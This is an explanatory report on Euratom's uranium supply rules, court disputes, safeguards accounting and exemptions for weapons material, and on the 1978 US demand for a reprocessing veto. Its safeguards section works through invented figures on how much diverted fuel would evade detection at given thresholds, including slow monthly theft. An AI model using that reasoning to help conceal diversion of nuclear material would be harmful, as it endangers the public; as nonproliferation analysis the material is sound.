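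Enriched uranium was initially handled differently because nearly all of it came from the United States. Euratom and the American government signed a cooperation agreement in November 1958, and the American Atomic Energy Commission, the Agency and the utilities negotiated the terms of supply together. The Agency collected forecasts from users before the Community asked the American government to raise its quantity limits. This arrangement was closer to the original plan, but the Americans wanted to know the user and purpose of each purchase. France told the Court that the Agency had never arranged a joint contract for several users.

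Article 60 would have had the Agency compare all offers with all orders before anyone signed a contract. Under the simplified procedure, the Agency instead reviewed finished deals one at a time and could only accept, change or stop them. It gave up the power to combine orders and bargain for a lower price, but it kept a veto and learned what most utilities were buying. France claimed in 1971 that the Agency had never used the veto. The Commission replied that the procedure did not give users "absolute freedom".

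### France and the seven-year clause

The Treaty set up the supply system partly as an experiment. Under Article 76 the Council could confirm the supply chapter after seven years, or replace it by a unanimous vote. The seven years ended on 31 December 1964. The Commission had proposed amendments a month earlier, but the Council neither adopted new rules nor confirmed the old ones.

France concluded that the chapter had lapsed. It stopped sending the Commission annual reports on uranium mining, and the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) began trading without the Agency. The CEA imported 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from West Germany, some plutonium from Canada, and 116 kg of plutonium from Italy's national electricity company. It also supplied the Italian nuclear energy committee with about 2,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4.7%.

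France argued in court that the Agency's work had become a formality. It said the expected shortage had turned into a surplus, the other members preferred cheap imports to French uranium, and none of them had suffered from France's conduct. The Commission answered that Europe still needed a common buyer because a few sellers dominated the market and politics affected access to their material. It also described common supply, inspection and ownership as three parts of one system. France replied that the inspection rules could work without common supply or ownership.

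The Commission's supervisory department, not the Agency, discovered the trades in 1968, which supports France's last point. The Agency's monopoly did not help it notice when a government stopped trading through the Agency. At least some of the material involved was plutonium.

On 14 December 1971 the European Court of Justice ruled against France. It held that the member states had transferred real powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only where the Treaty expressly allowed it. Article 76 was meant to let the supply system adapt to new circumstances. The old rules therefore remained in force until the Council replaced them, however long that took.

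The judges accepted that the Agency had not established a market price for enriched uranium and plutonium by matching supply with demand, but found that its part in the American agreement had guaranteed equal access to users in different member states. The rules remained binding even if the market had made them less necessary, and the Commission did not have to prove that France had harmed anyone. The Commission lost only on the mining reports, because the CEA had published much of the information each year and the Commission had never asked for more. The Court declared that France had broken the Treaty and ordered it to pay the costs.

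France lost the case, so the Agency kept its legal monopoly, but the ruling did not restore the market that the Treaty had planned. The Court did not require the Agency to abandon the simplified procedure, and the 1975 rules kept direct negotiation.

### A Portuguese mine without a buyer

Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU) mined uranium in Portugal. The country had no nuclear power stations, so ENU had to export everything it produced. About 73% went to the French utility Electricité de France (EDF) under a long-term contract. When EDF decided not to sign another, ENU had to depend on the spot market, where prices did not cover its production costs, and its unsold uranium piled up.

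In October 1987, and again a year later, ENU asked the Agency to use its right of option and buy 350 tonnes of uranium concentrate. According to the European Court of Justice's *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the Agency called the problem serious, and the Commission promised to look for a solution. In December 1989 the Commission agreed that the supply policy should include "a special course of action" for such cases. The Agency then asked European utilities to take the Portuguese uranium, but none did.

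ENU complained formally to the Commission on 21 December 1990, received an acknowledgement and sued in April 1991. The Court ruled in ENU's favour in February 1993. The judges treated the Agency's several years of inaction as an implied refusal to buy. The Commission therefore had a month to decide on ENU's complaint, and it had broken the Treaty by failing to do so.

This victory entitled ENU to an answer but did not guarantee it a sale. Five months later, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 July 1993* (1993) rejected every request. The Commission said that users could negotiate with any producer, inside or outside the Community, and that the Treaty contained no "Community preference" for European uranium. ENU had argued that utilities should not be free to import uranium while its own output was available, since Article 66 allowed direct purchases abroad only in limited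 circumstances. The Commission replied that this article was for crises in which users bypassed the Agency altogether. The utilities in this case still submitted their contracts to it.

The Commission also thought that ENU's prices were too high. It took the promised "special course of action" to mean only a serious effort to persuade utilities to buy, which it believed the Euratom Supply Agency had been making since 1987. The Agency lists two further judgments in the dispute, in September 1995 and March 1997, both of which ENU lost.

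The right of option therefore did not protect a struggling producer, because it allowed the Agency to buy ENU's natural uranium but did not oblige it to, even when ENU wanted to sell. This is a reasonable reading of a chapter that promises users equal access. It also meant the Agency would not pay to keep a European mine open as insurance against a future shortage.

### A German utility and cheap Russian uranium

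In November 1993 Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE), which operated a German nuclear power station, agreed to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL). With tails of 0.25%, this is enough for about 39 tonnes of fuel enriched to 5%, or roughly two years' supply for a large reactor. The Agency received the contract on 29 November. It noticed that the price was low and that the parties had not named the uranium's country of origin.

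When the Agency asked, BNFL replied on 14 December that the uranium would come from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, and probably from Russia. On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract on condition that none of the uranium came from the CIS, directly or indirectly. KLE objected that the ten working days had already expired. The Commission counted them from 15 December, the day after BNFL's answer, and so considered the decision just in time.

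KLE also argued that the Treaty gave the Agency no power to run a "diversification policy" or protect European producers from low prices. The *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* traces that policy to a Council resolution of September 1986, which called for the Community to import energy from more countries so that its supplies would be more secure and the risk of sudden price changes lower. For nuclear fuel, the Agency accepted a CIS share of about 20 to 25%. The European Commission thought a larger share would be hard to reconcile with long-term security and with the Community's agreements with other suppliers.

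The Commission based its legal argument on equal access. Article 61 excuses the Agency from meeting an order when there is a legal obstacle, and Article 52 prohibits privileged positions for particular users. The Commission reasoned that letting KLE buy more than its share of the cheap uranium would give it such a position, so Article 52 was a legal obstacle to the contract. It added that the Community's 1990 trade agreement with the Soviet Union required market-related prices, which it defined as prices that reflected production costs and matched those of producers in market economies.

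This reasoning turned a guarantee of access into a limit on it. The drafters wanted to prevent some users from taking so much that others went short. The Agency was now preventing a user from buying readily available uranium because Europe would become dependent on one region if every user bought as much. The argument is coherent if every utility faces the same limit. KLE complained that the Agency had never published its quotas and that some users were bypassing it. The Commission answered that there were no fixed quotas, that the Agency judged each contract separately and that an advisory committee of producers and users had discussed the policy. It responded to the allegation of bypassing only by saying that KLE could not rely on other people's illegal conduct.

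Article 65 would have been a more natural basis for choosing where the uranium came from. It allows the Agency to decide the geographical origin of imports, but only if the user gets terms at least as good as those in its own order. The Commission did not rely on this article, and doing so would have been difficult to square with making KLE give up a cheaper source. The decision also conflicted somewhat with the Commission's answer to ENU seven months earlier, which had stressed that utilities could choose their producers. The Commission could reconcile the two by saying that utilities were free to choose only as long as the contract respected the common supply policy.

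KLE sued for annulment and damages. It lost *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission* in the Court of First Instance on 25 February 1997, and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal on 22 April 1999, so the condition on its contract stood. The Agency had established that it could use its power to sign contracts to influence where Europe's uranium came from, although it no longer bought the uranium itself.

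### How equal the access was

None of the three disputes involved a utility that had run out of fuel. KLE could still receive uranium from BNFL under the signed contract, provided it came from elsewhere, and ENU was a seller that could not find customers. But uranium was plentiful, so these disputes were an easy test of the system. They don't show how well Article 60's rules for dividing scarce supplies would work in a shortage, when those rules would matter most.

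For an ordinary contract, the review meant a short delay and some paperwork for the utility. Article 54 also allows the Agency to charge for transactions to cover its expenses. An objection to a cheap source could cost the utility much more. On a contract of 400 tonnes, every extra dollar per kilogram adds $400,000 to the bill. KLE demanded compensation for the higher price of replacement uranium, and the Commission refused. Whether the policy was worth this cost depends on how likely the cheap supplier was to cut deliveries or raise its prices later. The utility paid the higher price immediately, while all users in the Community would share any benefit from more secure supply.

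Members with strong nuclear industries probably gained more than the others. The simplified procedure left prices to negotiation, which gives large utilities an advantage, and Article 62 let the owners of enrichment and reprocessing plants keep what they needed. France had also built its own enrichment plant, so it could ignore the Agency for years. The American agreement helped users in countries without plants by opening the main source of enriched uranium to them. But France complained that one member state had obtained uranium for a stockpile from the United States without the Agency telling other users that they might do the same.

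Article 70 could make the inequality worse. If the Council finds that a member state has persistently neglected uranium deposits worth mining, the state and its companies lose equal access to other sources within the Community. The article was meant to stop countries from relying on their neighbours' mines while leaving their own undeveloped. Portugal had developed its mines, as the article was meant to encourage, but this did not oblige utilities in other member states to buy ENU's uranium.

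## How does Euratom detect diversion, and why is weapons material exempt?

The Supply Agency reviews contracts, but it does not check what happens to uranium after delivery. The European Commission's inspectors do that under Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. They compare what a plant holds with what its operator has declared. They have no authority over material that a member state has set aside for defence, so France's nuclear weapons are exempt.

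### What operators must declare

Anyone who sets up or runs a plant that produces, separates or uses nuclear material must describe its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. For reprocessing plants, the Commission must also approve the chemical techniques, as far as safeguards require. Operators must keep records that let inspectors account for all the ore, natural uranium and special fissile material they use or produce.

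The Treaty leaves the details to a regulation that the Commission makes and the Council approves. From March 2005 this was *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards*. Its replacement, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards*, is dated 26 May 2025 and came into force on 6 July. Most of its new reporting forms apply only from 16 October 2028, so operators still use many of the old ones.

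One of the main changes is that operators of new plants must now send a preliminary declaration as soon as they have settled the main design options. The 2005 regulation required basic information 200 days before construction began. The change was made because cameras and measuring points are easier to include in a design than to add to a finished building. The French reactor developer Newcleo has begun this process for a reactor cooled by molten lead, according to World Nuclear News' *Newcleo submits SMR design for Euratom safeguards review* (2025).

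Once a plant holds nuclear material, the operator keeps accounts for each "material balance area", a part of the site where it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. It normally reports all changes in the stock within 15 days of the end of each month. Once a year it also counts and measures what is actually there, which is called a physical inventory, and sends the Commission the result within 30 days.

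### Why a large plant always has a discrepancy

The yearly report compares the measured stock with the stock that the books predict:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a power station the answer should be zero, because the fuel arrives in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. The operator calculates how much uranium has split in the reactor and how much plutonium has formed, and enters both in the accounts. A plant that makes or reprocesses fuel is harder to monitor because it handles uranium and plutonium as gas, powder or liquid. Some of this material sticks to pipes or ends up in scrap, and no scale or chemical analysis is exact.

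Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant makes 500 tonnes of reactor fuel a year, enough for about 25 large reactors. The uranium is enriched to 4.5%, and each total in the accounts has a standard deviation of 0.1%, so about two thirds of measurements fall within 0.1% of the true value.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) | Standard deviation (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60,000 | 60 |
| Receipts | 500,000 | 500 |
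| Shipments | 495,000 | 495 |
| Closing stock | 64,700 | 65 |

The material unaccounted for is 60,000 + 500,000 − 495,000 − 64,700 = 300 kg. If the four errors are independent, the standard deviation of the result is √(60² + 500² + 495² + 65²), or about 709 kg. A 300 kg shortfall is therefore within the error expected at a plant with good instruments where nothing has been diverted, and the same plant could easily show a 300 kg gain in another year.

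About 590 kg of this fuel, less than one standard deviation (709 kg), would be enough to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium for one implosion bomb, if the tails were left at the natural concentration. If inspectors raise the alarm only when the shortfall exceeds two standard deviations (1,418 kg), they will detect a loss of 590 kg about 12% of the time. If they lowered the threshold to one standard deviation, they would detect it 43% of the time, but would also accuse an honest plant about once every six years.

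More frequent inventories help detect a sudden theft. With a monthly balance, the plant receives and ships only about 42,000 kg between counts, and the standard deviation falls to about 106 kg, so a loss of 590 kg in a single month would stand out. A thief who took 49 kg a month for a year would still be hard to detect, because the twelve monthly balances added together have the same uncertainty as the annual one. Each count also interrupts production.

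The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the same scale weighs both receipts and shipments and reads slightly high, most of its error cancels, but if only the receiving scale reads high, the books record more uranium than arrived. The 2025 regulation therefore requires operators to record estimates of their random and systematic errors, and to test whether each balance is acceptable given those errors.

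The same percentage errors matter more for plutonium, because separated plutonium can be used in a weapon without enrichment. A reprocessing plant that handled 5,000 kg a year, with an error of 0.1% on both receipts and shipments, would have an uncertainty of about 7 kg, which is more than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb.

For this reason, inspectors do not rely on the accounts alone. They can agree with the operator to use seals, cameras and other surveillance, which show whether anyone has opened a container or used an unexpected route out of the building. If a container or barrier changes in a way that would make unauthorised removal possible, the operator must send a special report, even if nothing appears to be missing. When a batch moves, the receiver measures it again, and any difference from the sender's figure goes into the accounts.

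### How much uranium counts as a kilogram

The regulation counts nuclear material by type and enrichment, using a unit called the effective kilogram. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 1 kg at 20% counts as 0.2² = 0.04 effective kilograms.

| Material | Weight that equals one effective kilogram |
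|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 90% | 1.2 kg |
| Uranium at 20% | 25 kg |
| Uranium at 4.5% | 494 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10,000 kg |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or less) | 20,000 kg |

An operator must notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing a consignment of more than one effective kilogram for export from the Community, or for shipment between France and another member state. Operators must also give notice of smaller consignments if those sent to the same country may total more than one effective kilogram within twelve months. The duties are lighter for places that hold one effective kilogram or less.

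Squaring the enrichment makes sense for guarding against a thief, who could do little with reactor fuel, but less sense for guarding against a government that has centrifuges. The 590 kg of fuel in the example counts as 1.2 effective kilograms, while the 25 kg of bomb material that could be made from it counts as about 20, even though roughly three quarters of the separative work needed for bomb material is already done when the uranium is still fuel.

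### Access and penalties

The Commission consults a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, but does not have to do so before that inspector's later assignments. Under Article 81, inspectors "at all times have access to all places and data" that they need, and to the people who work with the material. Officials of the member state may accompany them but may not delay them. If someone refuses entry, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

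Article 83 lists the penalties for companies in order of severity. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical assistance, place the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

The penalties work best against a company whose government wants the rules obeyed, because the Commission and the government must agree on who will administer the company, and national authorities enforce an order to surrender material. If the government is responsible for the violation, the Commission can set it a deadline under Article 82 and then go directly to the Court, but it cannot put a ministry under administration. The dispute with France over its plutonium and uranium trades showed that the result may be a judgment several years later and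 an order to pay costs.

Article 80 comes closer to physical custody by allowing the Commission to require that surplus plutonium or enriched uranium be deposited with the Supply Agency or in a store that the Commission can supervise. But the material must be returned "forthwith" if whoever has the right to use it asks for it. Deposits could therefore reveal when a company wanted its plutonium back, but couldn't prevent a company entitled to the plutonium from getting it.

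### Declared use and peaceful use

Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts material from its "intended uses as declared by the users". The Energy Secretary, Tony Benn, gave Parliament the same description in January 1979 (Hansard, 1979). The Commission therefore checks that users do what they declared, whether or not the use is peaceful.

The IAEA applies a different test in countries without nuclear weapons, because its inspections check whether those countries are keeping their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make such weapons. A company that declares uranium for a power station but uses it in a research reactor has broken Euratom's rule, even though the uranium has not gone into a weapon. A government that openly declared uranium for a bomb would not be deceiving Euratom, but it would be breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it were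 a member without nuclear weapons.

Official descriptions now often merge the two. The European Commission (2025) presented the new regulation as a way to guarantee the peaceful use of civil material. That fairly describes the combined system, but the guarantee covers only civil material and depends on the promises that 26 of the 27 member states have made under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Because of those promises, a second inspectorate, the IAEA, also works in the Community. The non-nuclear-weapon members, Euratom and the IAEA concluded a safeguards agreement in 1973, and it entered into force on 21 February 1977. Operators send their accounts to the Commission, which may pass the data to the IAEA. The two bodies coordinate their inspections under a protocol meant to avoid duplication. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015), they agreed in January 2010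 to introduce "integrated safeguards" in all the non-nuclear-weapon members with significant nuclear activities, to reduce the burden of inspections.

One doubt about Euratom is that its members are inspecting themselves, and friendly governments might be slow to accuse one of their own. The IAEA also checks, so countries outside Europe do not have to rely on Euratom's findings alone. An additional protocol, in force since 2004, gives the inspectors a description of each nuclear site, including buildings where no nuclear material is supposed to be. This helps them look for undeclared material, which a material balance cannot detect because it covers only what has been declared.

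Article 77 also requires the Commission to check that users respect conditions set by foreign suppliers. Operators therefore label material in their accounts with codes for the countries whose conditions apply. If a plant mixes 600 kg of uranium under one country's conditions with 400 kg under none, 60% of the product, waste and losses carries that country's code, so nobody has to trace the original atoms. With the Commission's approval, an operator can also swap the codes of two equivalent batches without moving either.

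### Why French weapons material is exempt

Article 84 exempts from inspection material that is being specially processed for defence, and material that has been so processed and is kept in a military establishment under an operational plan. When the six governments negotiated the Treaty, France refused to give up the option of building a bomb, and the exemption reflects that refusal. France continued its military research and tested a bomb in 1960, two years after the Treaty took effect, as *Nuclear Policy in the EU from a Legal and Institutional Point-of-View* recounts. Britain already had nuclear weapons when it joined in 1973, and had the same exemption until it left.

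Read literally, Article 84 keeps plutonium under safeguards until its military processing begins, even if the government has already decided to put it in a bomb. The 2025 regulation does not apply to any material or plant that France has "assigned to meet defence requirements", so the government's decision exempts the plutonium before any processing begins.

The same decision ends the Community's ownership, which covers only material under safeguards. An authority that wanted to prevent bombs would find ownership most useful at this point.

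Some French sites handle both civil and military material. The regulation also includes an intermediate category for plants and material "liable to be assigned" to defence, for which the Commission and France agree on the extent of the safeguards. If a plant alternates between civil and intermediate material, France must describe its design to the Commission in the usual way. If a plant handles civil and defence material at the same time, France can withhold parts of the design for national security reasons. The full accounting rules still apply to the civil material in both kinds of plant.

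Such accounts are hard to make conclusive. Because uranium atoms are interchangeable, inspectors who can see only the civil side of a plant cannot rule out that military stock covered a civil shortfall, or that civil material replaced something on the military side. This is less of a proliferation concern in France than it would be elsewhere, because France already has nuclear weapons. It matters more to foreign suppliers who sold uranium on condition that it stayed in peaceful use.

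The IAEA's role in France is also narrower. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, and France joined it only in 1992. France had signed a voluntary agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in July 1978, which took effect in September 1981, but the agreement covers only the material that France designates. Euratom's inspectors are responsible for all civil material in the country, including any that France has not designated.

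### The naval reactor in Greenwich

Article 84 exempts defence material from safeguards but does not specify whether the rest of the Treaty applies to military activities. Britain and the Commission disagreed about this for several years. In 2001 the Commission rejected a British court's judgment on the question. The Defence Secretary, Geoff Hoon, replied that the government still believed the Treaty did not cover military activities (Hansard, 2001).

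The dispute reached the Court of Justice as Case C-61/03, *Commission v United Kingdom*. From 1962 to 1996 the Ministry of Defence ran a small reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich to train staff and support research for nuclear submarines. When the ministry dismantled it, the Commission asked for data on the disposal of the radioactive waste. Article 37 requires such data so that the Commission can judge whether a disposal plan might contaminate another member state. Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice for failing to apply* (2003) reported that the Commission also took Britain to court in October 2003 over waste from submarine refits at Devonport.

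The Commission argued that radiation from civil and military sources was equally dangerous to the public. Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed largely agreed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he advised the judges to find against Britain while protecting information that affected essential security interests.

The Court disagreed with him, and its Grand Chamber dismissed the case on 12 April 2005, as Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK for failing to fulfil its health and safety* (2005) reported. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the judges noted that the Treaty's preamble refers to peace and peaceful atomic energy. The treaty establishing the European Economic Community, which the same six states signed on the same day, has exceptions to protect national defence, while the Euratom Treaty has none. The judges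 inferred that the drafters had not needed any because the Euratom Treaty did not cover military activities.

This reasoning is open to question, because the Treaty does mention defence. Article 24 protects research results whose disclosure would harm a member's defence interests, and Article 84 exempts defence material from safeguards. If the whole Treaty already excluded military activities, that exemption might seem unnecessary. One answer is that a country can use the same material for electricity or weapons, so the safeguards chapter needs a rule for deciding when civil material becomes military.

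The ruling strengthened the military exemption because the Court excluded military uses from the Treaty as a whole, so France and Britain no longer had to rely only on the wording of Article 84. The Commission lost even though it had requested only information about waste from a training reactor, which would threaten military secrecy much less than inspecting a warhead store. Nuclear Engineering International noted that the Commission might still be able to request the data under another article, but would need the Council's support.

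### What Euratom itself prevented

Outsiders can learn little from the Commission about how well its inspectors detect diversion, because much of the evidence is confidential. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) summarises a review of the 2005 regulation, completed in 2022. The review found that the rules had worked well but had gradually become less effective as technology and the nuclear industry changed. It drew on contributions from 85 operators and 23 national authorities. They had the most experience of the rules, but they were also subject to them or responsible for them, and the inspectorate was reviewing its own system. The Commission held no public consultation, partly because safeguards information is sensitive.

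The memorandum describes the benefits as significant "even if intangible", because the aim is to prevent unlikely events with very serious consequences. That is a reasonable defence, but such prevention is hard to prove. If inspectors find no diversion, they may have deterred it, nobody may have tried it, or they may have missed it.

The Commission discovered that France was trading outside the Supply Agency, which is some direct evidence that Euratom could notice when a powerful member stopped following the rules. But this was a fairly easy test, because France defended its conduct openly. A government building a secret bomb would try much harder to conceal its trades.

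The Euratom Treaty did not forbid West Germany or Italy, both founding members, from building nuclear weapons, although France had wanted the Community to restrain German nuclear ambitions. Article 84 does not limit the exemption for defence material to France or to countries that already have nuclear weapons, so the Treaty allowed any founding member to assign material to defence. The Treaty's rules therefore don't explain why neither West Germany nor Italy is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

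The prohibition came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is why the 2025 regulation can reserve the defence exemption for France and treat every other member as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Since 1977 the IAEA has also inspected material in Germany and Italy, so we can't tell from the later record what Euratom would have achieved alone.

Other influences were also strong from 1958 to 1977, although those years look like a better test. Both countries belonged to NATO and relied on American promises to defend them, including with nuclear weapons, so they had less reason to build their own. They also depended on American enriched uranium, so a secret weapons programme would have endangered both their fuel supply and the alliance.

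Comparing countries also weakens the case that Euratom was the decisive reason countries did not build bombs. Japan has a large nuclear industry and has never belonged to Euratom, yet it has not built a bomb. It does belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and relies on American protection. France built a bomb even though it belonged to Euratom.

Euratom probably made a more modest contribution by letting neighbours that had recently been at war see one another's civil programmes. Governments that could see German accounts, and knew that inspectors checked them, had less reason to suspect a hidden programme and respond with one of their own. The 1946 American plan had treated this kind of suspicion as the underlying danger. Euratom's inspections could reduce it for civil material, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American protection made it easier for West Germany and Italy to go without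 military material.

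## What happened when the United States demanded a veto over European fuel in 1978?

The United States sold Euratom's members much of their enriched uranium, and in March 1978 Congress attached a new condition to future sales. European companies would need American permission before they reprocessed the spent fuel to separate its plutonium. This condition was a consent right, which lets a supplier state approve or forbid what a buyer does with supplied material. Euratom put off accepting it for nearly eighteen years. In 1996 Euratom accepted, and the United States gave its permission in advance and agreed to withdraw it only in serious cases.

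### American fuel before 1978

The two agreements that governed the trade took effect on 27 August 1958 and 25 July 1960, according to the preamble of their successor, the Official Journal of the European Communities' *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996). Congress limited how much enriched uranium the government could send to Europe and raised the limit as Europe built reactors, from 30,000 kg of uranium-235 in 1958 to 215,000 kg by 1973. That year, Congress held a hearing on adding another 368,000 kg. A large reactor's yearly fuel contains about 1,000 kg of uranium-235, so the new total would have supplied 100 large reactors for nearly six years.

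Under these agreements, Euratom needed American approval to transfer material to a country outside the Community, but companies within the Community could reprocess American fuel without such approval.

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, made this freedom look dangerous. The device contained plutonium that India had separated from the fuel of a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. Once India had its own reprocessing plant, neither supplier could stop it from extracting the plutonium.

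In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, President Ford (1976) said that no single nation could control the spread of reprocessing, and that American companies by then supplied less than half of all reactor exports. He wanted suppliers and customers to act together. In April 1977 President Carter proposed an international study of the alternatives, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, but Congress acted before the study had finished.

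### What the 1978 Act required

Congress cited "recent events" to justify the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which President Carter signed on 10 March. The Act set criteria for every export of nuclear fuel, and two of them went beyond the Euratom agreements. They required the buyer to get American approval before transferring the fuel to another country or reprocessing it. Both also applied to plutonium made from the fuel.

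The Act also required the President to renegotiate existing agreements at once. Under the U.S. Code's *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation*, he had to "vigorously seek" to apply the new conditions to material the United States had already delivered, including fuel that Europe had bought.

Existing partners had thirty days to agree to negotiate. If they did, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear exports, could keep approving sales to them for another 23 months. After that, the President could extend the exemption a year at a time, but only for a "group of nations" and only if he found that ending cooperation would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or security.

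When the US government considered a request to reprocess, it had to give most weight to "timely warning", meaning whether it would learn of any diversion well before a non-nuclear-weapon state could turn the plutonium into a bomb. Congress was more lenient towards plants that had already reprocessed power-reactor fuel, for which officials only had to "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. Congress also said it did not intend to prohibit foreign reprocessing permanently or unconditionally.

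To offer something in return, Congress asked for plans for a reserve of low-enriched uranium large enough to run 100 large reactors for a year (100,000 megawatt-years of electricity). Countries without nuclear weapons would qualify if they built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants and put existing ones under international auspices. The offer had little appeal for European governments that had already invested in such plants.

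### A dispute over the word "negotiations"

The thirty days ended on 9 April 1978. Eight of the nine member states were willing to talk, but France objected on principle because the existing agreement ran until 1995, as Reuters reported in The Press' *Confidence on supply of uranium* (1978). Euratom depended on the United States for all its highly enriched research fuel and about half its uranium for power stations. Roy Jenkins, the president of the European Commission, said he was reasonably sure Europe could avoid an embargo, though it might miss the deadline.

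It missed the deadline, and from then until July the Act barred the NRC from licensing new exports to Euratom unless the President overrode the ban. The three months mattered less to power stations, which order fuel well in advance, than to research reactors that used highly enriched uranium. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *HFR/LFR Petten*, the new American policy meant that the operator of a Dutch research reactor had to send spent fuel to South Carolina instead of a Belgian reprocessing plant, and prepare to replace uranium enriched to 90% with uranium enriched to 20%.

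An Indian editorial, the Girilal Jain Archive's *US blackmail*, complained that Washington was treating Europe gently. The NRC, it said, had just approved 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium for Western Europe, although Euratom had refused to negotiate.

In July Euratom agreed to "discussions", although the Act required "negotiations". It also insisted that the talks exclude anything under study in the international fuel-cycle evaluation until the evaluation was complete. Reprocessing was one of the evaluation's main subjects, so the talks began without the issue that divided the two sides. The American government accepted this as enough, and Euratom was exempt until 10 March 1980. In August the executive branch recommended an export licence, explaining in a document held by the NRC that Euratom's members had kept to their existing agreement.

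The exemption didn't guarantee quick deliveries. The NRC's public archive lists a meeting with the Euratom Supply Agency on 16 March 1979 about Europe's "urgent need" for highly enriched uranium (NRC, 2024).

The two sides met in November 1978 and September 1979 without settling the question of consent. In his letter to Congress, *Exports of Nuclear Fuels*, Carter (1980) announced that he would extend the exemption for a year. He argued that the United States had to show it was a reliable supplier if it wanted other countries to accept limits on proliferation. He and his three successors issued sixteen yearly waivers, the last in 1995. In each, the president formally found that enforcing the non-proliferation law against Europe would do more harm than good.

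### The case for a veto and the case against it

The United States argued that inspectors might detect a diversion of separated plutonium too late for anyone to react. A veto over reprocessing would let the supplier keep the plutonium in the spent fuel.

The Europeans first objected that the United States was reneging on a binding agreement. *Atomic rumblings*, an article from the early 1980s, reports that they saw even the yearly waivers this way, because Europe now needed the President's permission each March for something that had never required it. Their case was strong for fuel already delivered, which they had bought on other terms. It was weaker for future sales, because American nuclear cooperation agreements authorise trade but do not guarantee it, as Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for Congress.

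The Europeans also considered a veto unnecessary because Euratom and the IAEA already inspected the material. But inspections alone could not provide the warning time that Congress wanted. A better argument was that the largest reprocessing plants were in France and Britain, which already had nuclear weapons and did not need to divert American fuel to make them. The greater risk was that separated plutonium would later go to a country without weapons.

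That distinction led to a complaint of discrimination. The "timely warning" test concerned countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States might refuse plutonium to a German or Belgian company while a French one was free to use it. The Euratom Treaty promised users equal access, and governments without weapons were already sensitive about their lower status. France's military exemption had made the members unequal long before 1978, but an American veto would have extended this inequality to civil fuel.

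Some Americans agreed with the Europeans. A U.S. congressional committee publication includes the objection that Western Europe did not intend to slow its breeder programmes, which aimed to run reactors on plutonium, and that the policy ignored advances in safeguards. In 1981 GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the Act's short-term effect had been limited, partly because few foreign governments had accepted it. GAO recommended selective changes.

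### Permission for thirty years

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration offered Euratom and Japan approval, lasting up to thirty years, to reprocess American fuel. Euratom was unenthusiastic because its existing agreement required no approval. This advantage would end when the agreement expired on 31 December 1995.

The two sides opened formal negotiations in March 1992 and held fifteen sessions. According to the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995), the Commission asked early in 1994 for a waiver of the Act's requirements. Secretary of State Warren Christopher refused that June but promised flexibility. The Commission then tried to get approvals that would be as dependable as a waiver.

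Talks broke down in March 1995. Wilkie (1995), in *Nuclear trade at risk after EU-US talks break down*, estimated that more than $2 billion of existing and future trade was at stake. British Nuclear Fuels was building a £300 million plant at Sellafield to make plutonium fuel, mainly for Japan, but Japan needed American permission to use it because the original uranium was American. The French foreign minister wanted to keep the subject off the Council's agenda until after his country's presidential election.

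The negotiators reached agreement in May and signed it on 7 November 1995. Congress had to review the text, so the old agreement expired before the new one took effect on 12 April 1996. The European Commission had expected industry to cope with a short gap, but warned that a gap of many years could endanger up to 10 billion ecus of European business.

| Activity with American material | Before 1996 | Under the 1996 agreement |
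|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing in the Community | No American approval needed | Approved in advance at plants in a declared peaceful programme |
| Transfer outside the Community | Approval case by case | Approved in advance for many transfers to countries that meet agreed non-proliferation conditions |
| Enrichment up to 20% | No American approval needed | No American approval needed |

The United States thus gained a right to approve reprocessing and immediately approved it. The two sides described the result differently to their own legislators and ministers. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting the EURATOM-United States Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement*, Clinton (1995) said the agreement would "substantially upgrade" American controls. The European Commission told the Council that the consent was "de facto irrevocable".

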